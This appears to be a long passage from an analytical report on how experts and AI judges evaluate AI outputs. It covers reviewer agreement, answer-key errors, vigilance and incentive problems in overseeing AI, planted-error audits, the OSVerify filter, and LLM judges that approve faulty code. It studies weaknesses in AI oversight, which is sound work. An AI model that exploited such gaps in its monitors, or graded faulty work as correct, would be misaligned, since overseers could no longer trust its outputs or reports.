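A rater who compares research proposals has even less to go on, because the research hasn't happened yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models can predict experienced researchers' preferences among proposals for AI safety research. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. To build the test, Baig and colleagues first had to measure how much the researchers agreed with each other.

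Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 infer questions that might have led to 93 proposals by human researchers, and added some questions of their own. The model then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions, 135 in all. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field served as reviewers, with four reviewing the proposals for each question. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

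To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preference between two proposals with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion. The results for proposals that answered the same question were:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
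| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels | 53% | 49% |

The researchers' first judgements agreed 53 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. The rise to 68 per cent comes from both holding the discussion and counting only judgements made with strong confidence. Across all confidence levels, agreement was slightly lower after the discussion than before it. Perhaps talking to a colleague mainly helped researchers learn when they had good reason to be confident. The 68 per cent also rests on only about 60 comparisons, so its margin of error is roughly 12 points either way, and even the rise from 59 per cent among confident researchers could be noise.

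To select the clearest cases, Baig and colleagues then kept pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart, if that researcher had strong confidence about both after discussion. The two proposals could answer different questions. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. This gave 166 pairs, which they cut to 92 so that no proposal appeared more than ten times.

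For many of these pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues therefore took each proposal's score at random from one of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, and compared the two scores. The higher-scoring proposal matched the official answer in 77 per cent of the 85 pairs that did not tie. According to their summary, agreement was 83 per cent where another researcher had scored both proposals, but this figure covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

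The selection leaves out the pairs that the researchers were unsure about or scored close together, and only 50 of the 135 proposals remain. That makes sense for a test, since a question without an agreed answer can't measure a model's accuracy. But someone choosing which research to fund has to decide the close cases too, and the 77 per cent figure is little guide to how far a researcher can be trusted on those. Each correct answer is also still a single researcher's verdict, and one researcher supplied 38 of the 92. Without the four most frequent proposals, agreement falls to about 70 per cent.

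This limits what any model could score. If the researcher behind each answer and the researchers who checked it were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, 77 per cent agreement would mean that each was right about 87 per cent of the time (agreement is a² + (1 − a)², where a is accuracy). A model with perfect judgement would then match only about 87 per cent of the answers.

The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60 per cent, and the worst, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 41 per cent. With 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would score between about 40 and 60 per cent on 95 per cent of attempts. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would be expected to score about 60 per cent, although Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5 as narrowly above chance. Random guessing probably produces a wider range than 40 to 60 per cent, because some proposals appear in several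 pairs.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it spent more effort on reasoning. It scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, when it could see those questions, but only 31 per cent on the 18 pairs that answered the same question. The models seem to have preferred whichever proposal answered the question better, although they were instructed to judge the proposals on their merits. Hiding the question raised five leading models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 points. This preference is a plausible explanation for the low score, but 18 pairs is a small sample.

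Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort 129 disagreements from the researchers' recorded discussions by their main cause. In about a third of them, someone had misread the proposal, both researchers found it confusing, or someone didn't know of relevant earlier work. More time might have prevented many of these, since the researchers had only about six minutes per proposal before discussion. Another 44 per cent came from different expectations about what would work or different weights on importance, novelty and feasibility. In those cases, a more careful review by one researcher would not have shown what another would think.

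### What a second check adds

When valid outputs are rare, even a fairly accurate rater can accept more invalid outputs than valid ones. Suppose an AI system produces 2,000 outputs, of which 5 per cent are valid, as in the example of the overloaded specialist. An expert who accepts 95 per cent of valid outputs and 10 per cent of invalid ones will accept 95 of the 100 valid outputs and 190 of the 1,900 invalid ones. Only a third of the 285 outputs she accepts are valid.

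A second expert with the same error rates now checks those 285 without seeing the first verdict. If the second expert's mistakes are independent of the first's, about 90 valid outputs and 19 invalid ones get through, so 83 per cent of the accepted outputs are valid. The extra check adds only 14 per cent to the number of reviews, because nobody looks again at the 1,715 outputs that the first expert rejected. (The five valid outputs among those are lost.)

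Two experts in the same field often won't make independent mistakes, because they may have learned the same techniques and trust the same well-known results. A fluent argument with a subtle gap may fool both. If the second expert repeats half of the first's false acceptances, 95 invalid outputs pass along with the 90 valid ones, so only 49 per cent of the outputs that pass are valid.

The benefit and the cost of the second check both depend on how many outputs are valid to begin with:

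| Valid outputs at the start | Valid share after one check | After a second, independent check | After a second check that repeats half the false acceptances | Extra reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 83% | 49% | 14% |
| 20% | 70% | 96% | 82% | 27% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 95% | 53% |

A second opinion therefore takes the least extra work, and helps most, when most outputs are bad. Shared mistakes can undo much of the gain, so it may be worth choosing a second expert who works differently, even one who is slightly less accurate. For example, one could read the proof while the other searches for a counterexample.

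### Errors in reviewed answer keys

A benchmark's answer key is a collection of expert verdicts that many other people use, so its mistakes are more likely than most to be found. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024, after three software developers had screened each one. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems in February 2026, and The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4 per cent of those had faulty tests that reject correct solutions.

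OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, which are the most likely to have faulty tests, so the rate for the whole set is probably much lower. But 59.4 per cent of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16 per cent of the full 500 have faulty tests, even though each problem had gone through three human checks.

Mathematics has had similar trouble. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems by professional mathematicians. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), it published a corrected version after finding errors in 42 per cent of all the problems, though some may not have changed an answer. Humanity's Last Exam is a large collection of expert-written questions. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29 per cent of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflict with published research.

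When strong solvers keep failing a problem, the answer key may be wrong, so these problems are good ones for scarce experts to recheck. But this method only finds keys that reject correct answers. If an expert and the AI systems make the same mistake, the systems pass, and the results give no reason to recheck the key.

### When almost nobody else is qualified

Only a handful of people may be able to judge some outputs competently. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, dealt with this by choosing the experts first. They found researchers whose NeurIPS submissions were not yet public and gave the central question of each paper to an AI agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built to handle. The agent ran on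 Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and computing time for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed its work as if for a conference.

Both experts clearly rejected the paper, scoring it 2 and 1 out of 6, with confidence of 4 and 5 out of 5. They had spent months on the same question, so they were better able to judge whether the agent had made progress than an ordinary conference reviewer with a few hours. But they were far from neutral. They knew that an AI had written the paper, they had their own preferred approach to the question, and they were co-authors of the study that reports their verdicts.

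Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the reviews were not blind, but describe the papers as unambiguously poor. The reasons in the reviews support that judgment better than the scores do. One reviewer objected that the agent had concluded that no signal from inside a model could work after trying a few that failed. Anyone who understands the argument can see that the conclusion doesn't follow, and much the same objection appears in the agent's own automated review. Both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have been enough to disqualify them.

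The automated reviews provide weaker support than they seem to. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agent's reviews of its own work never recommended acceptance, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer who rejects everything would have done the same. One external AI reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts. Repeating one experiment with another company's model led to similar failures, which makes the result less likely to be specific to one model but does not test the human reviewers' judgement.

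Outsiders would have found an acceptance or a borderline verdict harder to confirm than these rejections, and there might have been nobody else to ask. Kirgis and colleagues also report that an expert review takes days, so they could study only two papers.

Even with one qualified expert, an organiser could remove some of the bias, for example by mixing the AI's paper with human papers on the same question and hiding who wrote which. Comparable human papers may not exist, though. The expert could also judge a few of the same outputs again months later. If the verdicts change, at least one of them was wrong or the case was too close to call, but an expert whose verdicts stay the same may still be consistently too harsh.

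### The case for a single rater

When the aim is to compare two AI systems, having one person rate both can be more accurate than having a different person rate each, because the single rater's leniency cancels out. With the variances from the first example and 100 outputs per system, the standard error of the difference between the systems is 0.10 with one rater and 0.30 with a different rater for each system.

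The best expert may also be better alone than as part of a panel. If three raters are each right 70 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority verdict is right 78 per cent of the time. One expert who is right 85 per cent of the time is more accurate and needs a third of the hours. This is not unusual in a specialised field, where the second and third most qualified people may be far behind the first.

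A single rater is also faster, since nobody has to wait for a colleague or settle a disagreement. Everyone knows who is responsible for the verdict, whereas two people who approve something together may each assume that the other looked at the difficult part. A named rater also has reason to record past mistakes and learn from them, which is harder when a committee made them.

Relying on a single rater for consistency, however, lets that rater's blind spots affect every output. Cortes and Lawrence argue that some variation between reviewers can be useful because it keeps the same kind of paper from losing out every time. An unusual but valid proof that one mathematician dismisses might get a fair reading from another, but that can't happen if the first mathematician judges every such proof.

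A developer can keep one rater in charge and still estimate how often others would disagree by having another expert judge a random sample of outputs, including some that the rater rejected, without seeing the first verdict. If the two agree on 80 per cent of 50 outputs, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. A sample of that size is too small to reveal a slight bias, but it is enough to distinguish a rater whose colleagues mostly agree from one whose verdicts they would often reverse.

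## How a reviewer's accuracy changes under load

A reviewer's chance of catching a fault depends on working conditions, although the calculations so far used a fixed value. Naito cites research on patent examiners who had fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then searched less and granted more patents, and the average validity of those patents was lower. Reviewers of AI output face four problems besides haste. Their attention fades over a long session, they miss more faults when faults are rare, they may come to rely on a machine that is usually right, and they can no longer take fluent writing as a sign of competence.

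### Attention over a long session

In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began the experimental study of how well people keep watch over long periods. In his best-known task, people watched a clock-like device and reported when its pointer made an occasional double step. According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, he found that detections declined reliably after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

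Psychologists still disagree about what changes during the watch. Signal detection theory separates a watcher's sensitivity (how well the person can tell targets from everything else) from the criterion (how much evidence the person wants before reporting one). Sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Take a reviewer who, early in the day, objects to 80 per cent of faulty outputs and 10 per cent of sound ones, which gives a d′ of 2.1. By late afternoon she objects to only 60 per cent of the faulty ones. If she now objects to 3 per cent of the sound ones, d′ is still 2.1, and she has only become more reluctant to object. If she still objects to 10 per cent of them, d′ has fallen to 1.5, and she really has become worse at telling the two apart.

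Early experiments found both patterns, and Klein and Feltmate think a third explanation deserves more attention, which is that people may stop paying attention for part of the watch. The remedy depends on the cause. Letting a reviewer record a doubt without rejecting the output might help someone who has become reluctant to object, but it won't help someone whose mind has wandered.

Short breaks within a review seem better than a strict limit on session length. The evidence for breaks is fairly direct. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detections and the slowing of responses. The evidence for a limit is weaker, because Mackworth's half hour comes from watching for brief signals, whereas a page of proof stays in view for as long as the reader needs it. A strict 30-minute limit would also split a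 90-minute review into three sessions, and the reviewer might spend a good part of each one recalling the argument so far.

### When faults become rare

In the original experiment on rare targets, Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage images. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when 50 per cent of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found the same effect in searches for letters and road hazards, and among trained radiologists and airport security officers.

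If the same miss rates applied to AI outputs, a reviewer of 1,000 outputs would miss 35 faults when half the outputs were faulty and three when 1 per cent were. The better system would still leave far fewer faults undetected, but the reviewer would have missed fewer than one if she had stayed as careful, so her lower vigilance offsets some of the improvement.

The effect may have several causes. People stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, and they may want more evidence before they call something a target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) used 60 participants to compare targets that appeared in 10 and 50 per cent of displays, and attributed the effect mainly to wandering attention. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the original finding needs qualifying because the cause is sometimes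 a motor habit, where people who keep pressing "absent" start to press it too quickly. A developer who approves code with one click could make that mistake, but a mathematician writing a report on a proof is unlikely to.

The effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare ones, and they also increased false alarms. Another team eliminated the effect by asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was there. The equivalent for a proof would be to ask for its weakest step instead of whether any step is wrong. But the effect returned when researchers also asked whether the chosen item was actually a target.

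Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. They asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. Each student did this twice, once with 50 extra displays that came with feedback. Some students saw the extra displays as a block in the middle of the task, and half of those displays contained a T. For the other students, the extra displays were scattered through the task and all contained a T. Both versions helped students find more of the Ts in the original 250 displays, while false alarms stayed below about 2 per cent.

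The benefit didn't extend to every kind of target. When people searched for both T and O, they gained more on whichever letter appeared more often in the extra displays. A reviewer who practises on sign errors may therefore become no better at noticing a missing assumption. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. All of these findings come from visual searches, many lasting only a few seconds. Finding a gap in an argument takes understanding as well as looking, so the size of the effect in expert review is unknown.

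### Relying on a machine that is usually right

A reviewer who has approved 99 sound outputs from one system will expect the next to be sound, but professionals don't always defer to the machine. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of professional radiologists by Alex Moehring and colleagues. The AI tool alone outperformed about three quarters of the radiologists, yet those with access to it did about as well on average as those without. The radiologists who used the tool gave its predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, and treated them as separate evidence even though they and the AI were often looking at the same information.

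An experiment with software developers is closer to the review of AI-written work. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report in *Plausible Is Not Enough* that Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision. The experiment varied the complexity of the code and whether a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but the developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex. That is a problem for expert review, because much of the work is difficult.

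Reviewers increasingly also have a second AI system's assessment of the output. If they record their own verdict before seeing it, the two judgements stay separate, and a colleague can weigh them knowing what each rests on. The radiologists' double-counting is a reason to do this. But the same radiologists already gave the AI too little weight, and committing to a verdict first might make people even less willing to change it. The case for the practice therefore rests mostly on related findings. A team could test it with little effort by keeping both verdicts and checking which was right when they differed.

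### Why vigilance costs more as the AI improves

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that research on reliance has often focused on the individual and overlooked the rewards and performance measures that person works under. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school study these incentives and describe a "human-AI contracting paradox", in which a more accurate AI system makes it more expensive to keep its supervisor vigilant.

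An employer who pays someone to check AI output usually can't see how hard that person is checking. In an invented example, a careful check costs the reviewer $30 worth of effort and catches 80 per cent of errors, while approving the output unread costs nothing and catches none. The employer pays a bonus B whenever the final output is correct. If the AI errs with probability p, careful checking raises the reviewer's chance of the bonus by 0.8p, so it is worth the effort only if

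0.8 × p × B ≥ $30.

The bonus has to be at least $375 if 10 per cent of outputs contain errors, and $3,750 if 1 per cent do. The employer also pays almost the full amount on every output, because nearly all of them would have been correct without checking.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs and the reviewer is indifferent to risk, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. The payment must also grow under random spot checks and under more elaborate bonus schemes that depend only on whether outputs are correct, but the proven minimum for these grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. Cutting the error rate from 10 to 1 per cent doubles that minimum instead of multiplying it by ten.

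The result assumes that the reviewer knows how often the AI errs, cannot tell in advance which outputs are wrong, and cares only about money and effort. It also depends heavily on the assumption that payments cannot be negative. In the example, a $3,750 fine for each missed error would give the same incentive as the bonus, and a careful reviewer would lose only $7.50 per output on average. But few people would sign such a contract, and a fault in a proof might not surface until years after the reviewer was paid.

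The assumption about motives is the easiest to dispute. Many experts would be ashamed to approve a false theorem, and some enjoy finding the flaw in one. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* says that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails, but this is an untested assumption of its model. The article still usefully suggests that when an AI system is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, reviewers should concentrate on the weak ones, where a check is likely to find errors. It also warns that an employer could rationally accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps its supervisors attentive.

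### Fluent writing that proves nothing

In a hypothetical set of reports, half are sound, and 80 per cent of the sound ones are well written, compared with 20 per cent of the unsound ones. A well-written report then has an 80 per cent chance of being sound. If an AI system writes both kinds equally well, that chance falls to 50 per cent. Reviewers who still rely on the quality of the writing will trust reports too much, and those who stop relying on it will have to read more.

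Naito cites findings that readers tend to judge text as true when it is easy to process. People find this cue hard to give up. A warning label doesn't solve the problem, because in other experiments labelling content as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate whether or not it was true. Naito also reports an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2025, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that were probably invented. Looking up a reference takes only a minute, so the reviewers probably missed these because the reference lists looked normal and nobody checked them.

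Reviewers need knowledge from outside the document to catch subtler faults. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a study of code review at a large software company, includes an interview with a developer who described one AI-written fix. It solved the reported problem but would have introduced a new fault in how everyone viewed their mail, and the team noticed only after the code had gone in.

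Reports and proposals pose the same problem, though the evidence is more anecdotal. In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, Tate and Yang draw on an industry panel to describe staff who generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, often outside their own field. The staff then send it to an expert for a "sanity check" that takes hours, and experts who cannot keep up sometimes let the report through.

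### What developers say they do with AI-written code

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking each matching questions about code changes written by people and by AI. About 65 per cent initially trusted the AI-written changes less. The table gives the share who chose each answer.

| Answer | Human-written code | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
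| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Blocks a change while part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves such a change and notes the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Runs or inspects tests to verify difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |

These developers run or inspect the tests more often for AI-written code but trust a passing result less, partly because the AI may have written the tests too. They prefer their own reasoning as evidence, which also takes most of their time. Among the 158 who explained why AI-written code was harder to approve, 41 per cent mentioned missing knowledge of the project and 29 per cent code that looked right but wasn't.

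Developers under pressure cannot always review code as thoroughly as they want. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of them with heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. Thirty-five per cent of those asked said they fell short at least half the time. Forty-seven per cent said this happened more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 19 per cent said less often. Over half felt more drained by reviewing. One interviewee said that many colleagues "rubber stamp" changes.

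To save time, 57 per cent of reviewers choose which parts of a change to look at, and 41 per cent decide at the start whether to review it in depth, wait for the author or skip it. They used to base these choices partly on the author's record. That works less well when they can't tell how much of the code the author has read, and one interviewee now reviews every change as closely as he would an intern's.

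Developers in the two surveys say they demand more evidence, which seems to conflict with the fall in substantive review that He and colleagues measured in a company's records. Both could be true if reviewers are stricter with the changes they examine but examine a smaller share. Developers may also be describing how they would like to review rather than how they do. Only about 9 per cent of the people Newman and colleagues invited took part, so their percentages may not hold for the whole company.

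AI review tools don't seem to have solved the problem. Newman and colleagues compared four measures of AI use in review with how hard developers found it to keep up, and none was associated with less difficulty. Those who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, perhaps because overloaded people are more likely to try it. Yet 78 per cent of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68 per cent thought it had made them faster. The tools may well save time on each change while the growing number of changes uses that time up. Respondents also worried about relying on AI, with 46 per cent saying that at least half the time they feared their own review was insufficient after doing so, and the survey found no good remedy for this.

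### Measuring misses with planted errors

A reviewer can't count the faults she missed, but someone else can plant known faults among the outputs she reviews and count how many she catches. Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection systems, which insert an image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who detects the image learns immediately that it was artificial. Becker and colleagues note that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

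The difficulty with expert review is the small sample size. If the specialist who can do 20 reviews a week catches 7 of 10 planted faults, her catch rate is probably between 35 and 93 per cent (the 95 per cent interval). If she also finds 14 real faults, the best estimate is that there were 20 real faults in total, but given that interval there could be anywhere from 15 to 40. Catching 70 of 100 planted faults would narrow the range for her catch rate to about 60 to 79 per cent.

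Ten planted outputs take up half of the reviewer's week, and a hundred would take five weeks. An organiser can reduce the time lost by planting each fault in a real output that needs review anyway. Her review of the rest of that output then still counts, unless she stops reading when she finds the planted fault. Somebody also has to keep a reliable list of the planted faults and remove them all afterwards.

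Planted errors can also fix the incentive problem that Bastani and Cachon describe. Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers a bonus for each planted error they correct, so that the reward depends on how many errors the employer plants rather than on how often the AI fails. In the earlier example, planting errors in 10 per cent of outputs and paying $375 for each one caught makes a careful check just worthwhile. The expected bonus is $30 per output, whether the AI errs in 1 per cent of its outputs or 0.01 per cent.

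This works only if reviewers can't recognise the planted errors, since otherwise they could correct those and approve the rest without checking. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering a correct AI output or reusing past AI mistakes that people have corrected. Past mistakes look more natural, but they include only faults that somebody noticed, so a reviewer could catch all of them and still miss the kinds of error that everyone has missed so far.

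The measurement also changes the reviewer's behaviour. Someone who knows that a tenth of the outputs she reviews contain planted faults will expect to find faults, and Becker and colleagues think this expectation is why detection improves. If so, her measured catch rate is a fair guide to her accuracy while the planting continues, but is probably too high for the weeks after it stops.

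## What machines can check before the expert does

Triage means deciding which outputs an expert sees, and in what order. An automatic filter can do part of this before the expert starts, but it can make the same two errors as a human rater. If it is too strict, it discards valid outputs, and probably nobody will look at those again. If it is too lenient, it sends the expert invalid outputs. When valid outputs are rare, the first error tends to be worse, because a discarded proof may have been the only good one that week, while reading an extra bad one takes the expert an hour or two.

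Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore set a limit on false rejections and then reject as many invalid outputs as they can within it. They measure the expert's workload as the number of outputs she must review for each valid one that gets through the filter:

reviews per retained valid output = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR)/(p(1 − FNR)).

p is the share of outputs that are valid. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of invalid outputs that the filter rejects, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of valid outputs that it rejects. The 1 stands for the valid output itself, and the fraction stands for the invalid outputs that pass the filter with it.

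Without a filter, TNR and FNR are both zero and the formula reduces to 1/p, or 20 reviews if 5 per cent of outputs are valid. A filter with a TNR of 60 per cent and an FNR of 5 per cent brings this down to 1 + (0.95 × 0.4)/(0.05 × 0.95) = 9 reviews.

That would still be too much for the specialist who receives 200 outputs a week and can review 20. The table shows what she would find if she reviewed a random sample of the outputs that passed each filter.

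| Filter | Valid outputs passed | Invalid outputs passed | Total | Valid outputs found in 20 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 190 | 200 | 1.0 |
| TNR 60%, FNR 5% | 9.5 | 76 | about 86 | 2.2 |
| TNR 90%, FNR 30% | 7 | 19 | 26 | 5.4 |
| TNR 94.5%, FNR 5% | 9.5 | 10.5 | 20 | 9.5 |

To fit the specialist's limit while losing only 5 per cent of the valid outputs, the filter would have to reject about 94.5 per cent of the invalid ones. If no filter is that good, she may do better with one that discards 30 per cent of the valid outputs. The filter in the second row passes 9.5 valid outputs, but about seven of them go unread. A tight limit on false rejections protects valid outputs only if somebody eventually reads everything that passes. If the filter scores each output, she can also start with the most promising one and work down until her time runs out, without a fixed cut-off.

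### Finding an error and confirming one

Checking whether a particular step is wrong is usually easier than searching a whole argument for a wrong step. Nie and colleagues found an example when they rechecked a benchmark that mathematicians had already labelled step by step. One proof concerned a large rectangle divided into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. It included the claim that every cut must run all the way across the large rectangle. But if one wide rectangle sits on top of two narrow ones, the vertical cut between the narrow ones stops halfway up. A quick sketch confirms this, yet the mathematicians had labelled the proof valid. Nie and colleagues relabelled five of the benchmark's 42 supposedly valid solutions as invalid.

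Their system, OSVerify, has language models do the finding and the confirming separately:

1. A model splits the solution in two, then splits each half again unless it is already too small to divide usefully. This gives up to seven overlapping pieces, namely the whole solution, two halves and four quarters.
2. For each piece, a model lists possible errors and explains how each could invalidate the solution. It always has the full problem and solution as well, because a sound step can look wrong out of context.
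3. A validator, which is also a language model, takes one proposed error at a time and labels it as not real, minor or substantial. A substantial error is one that invalidates the solution. The validator does this 16 times, and the share of "substantial" labels is that error's score.
4. The solution's score is the highest score of any of its proposed errors. If this reaches a set threshold, OSVerify rejects the solution.

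Using the highest score makes sense because one fatal error is enough to sink a proof. But it also makes the validator's own mistakes expensive. Suppose a valid solution attracts ten imaginary errors, and the validator has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly confirming each. If those chances are independent, the solution has nearly a 10 per cent chance of rejection. (On one benchmark, OSVerify proposed an average of about 3.4 errors per solution.)

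Nie and colleagues also trained a version of the validator on 1,687 proposed errors. When a proposed error came from a valid solution, they rewarded the validator for dismissing it. For invalid solutions, another copy of the model with access to the reference answer decided which proposed errors were fatal. So the training also relied on a model's judgement, but that model had much better information than the validator would have in use.

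### How much work the filter saved

The tests used three collections of mathematical solutions already labeled valid or invalid. Putnam100 has 50 valid and 58 invalid solutions to problems from an undergraduate competition, and Hard2Verify has 37 valid and 163 invalid ones. FirstProof-Eval has 35 valid and 59 invalid solutions to the First Proof project's 20 research problems. Nie and colleagues used two fairly weak OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-5-mini, and withheld the reference solutions. They wanted to imitate research in which the problem is too hard for the model that checks it.

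The table compares OSVerify with a simpler method in which the model judges the whole solution 16 times and the votes decide. It gives the share of invalid solutions each method rejected with gpt-oss-120b while rejecting no more than 5 per cent of the valid ones.

| Benchmark | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
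| FirstProof-Eval | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On average, OSVerify left 46 per cent fewer invalid solutions for an expert to review than voting did, or 57 per cent fewer with the trained validator. The same calculation for gpt-5-mini, without training, gives about 35 per cent. Raising the number of votes from 16 to 64 didn't improve voting's results on either benchmark that Nie and colleagues tried with gpt-oss-120b.

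On the research problems, about four in ten invalid solutions still got through. That is close to the filter with a TNR of 60 per cent, which left the specialist with 86 outputs a week. One result, 94.8 per cent, exceeded the 94.5 per cent she needs. The trained version achieved it on Putnam100 with the best settings for a budget of about 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) per solution. But Putnam100 consists of competition problems, and Nie and colleagues picked the settings after seeing the results.

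They also chose the thresholds in the table using the same solutions they tested on, whereas in practice a threshold has to be fixed in advance. For Putnam100, they also tried fixing it in advance, using 100 other valid solutions and aiming for an FNR of 5 per cent. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and two of the 50 valid ones, while the voting method had to accept every solution to stay within the limit. This gives some support to the comparison, though a threshold set on one competition may not suit another field.

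The true rate of false rejections could also be above the 5 per cent limit even when the test result is within it. FirstProof-Eval has only 35 valid solutions, so the limit allows one false rejection, and one in 35 is consistent with a true rate as high as about 15 per cent.

Nie and colleagues also use AUROC to support separating the two tasks. AUROC is the chance that a judge gives a higher rejection score to a randomly chosen bad case than to a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On FirstProof-Eval, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged named errors.

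The two figures rely on different labels, however. People had labelled whole solutions as valid or invalid, while a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, judged which named errors were real and substantial. The 0.90 measures agreement with another AI system, which might share some of gpt-oss-120b's mistakes. It also leaves out errors that were never proposed. The rise from 35.9 to 58.0 per cent in rejected solutions is better evidence, because it uses human labels and counts those missed errors as failures.

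### Mistakes in research papers

For real research papers, Nie and colleagues switched to the strongest commercial models. They ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints, each of which claims to solve a central problem in its field, and report that it found nontrivial mistakes in all 11. They say human experts confirmed these mistakes, but they don't name the experts. The errors they say the original authors confirmed were in other papers, some already published in leading journals. They also don't report how many false alarms the experts had to go through.

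The main conclusions of all 11 preprints survived correction, so a filter that rejected every paper with a confirmed mistake could have discarded 11 correct results. A proof with a gap is invalid as written, but rejecting it permanently is wasteful if someone can fix the gap in an afternoon. It makes more sense to send the specific error back to the author, or to the AI system that wrote the proof, and check the revised version.

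OSVerify also checked candidate proofs for an AI system that later proved three open statements in the Langlands programme, a large network of conjectures connected with number theory. Nie and colleagues say experts also confirmed these proofs. One of OSVerify's creators, Shurui Liu, is credited on the papers that present the proofs, so the case isn't an independent test of the tool.

### Judges that share the author's mistake

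An LLM judge, a language model used to grade an AI system's outputs, can miss an error for the same reason that the system made it. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs and Claude Opus 4.8 helped grade them. The highest-scoring programs served as examples for the next batch. One task was to merge intervals of numbers that overlap or touch. The winning programs also merged intervals with a gap between them, so that (1, 2) and (3, 4) became (1, 4).

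Hidden tests exposed the fault. Each run produced 96 programs. In one run, 90 of them failed these tests but still got high scores from the grading system, and in another run 93 did. When explaining one perfect score, the judge quoted the faulty line and described its behavior as correct. Using separate steps to find and confirm errors would probably not have helped, because the judge had already found the right line and misjudged it.

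Gozel then made the judge write its own program before seeing the others, and accepted only programs that matched it. After that, no faulty program for the interval task got a high score. But on a second task, reading durations from text, the number of faulty programs with high scores rose from 37 and 41 in the two runs to 50 and 75. The judge's own program was wrong, so the judge favoured programs with the same fault.

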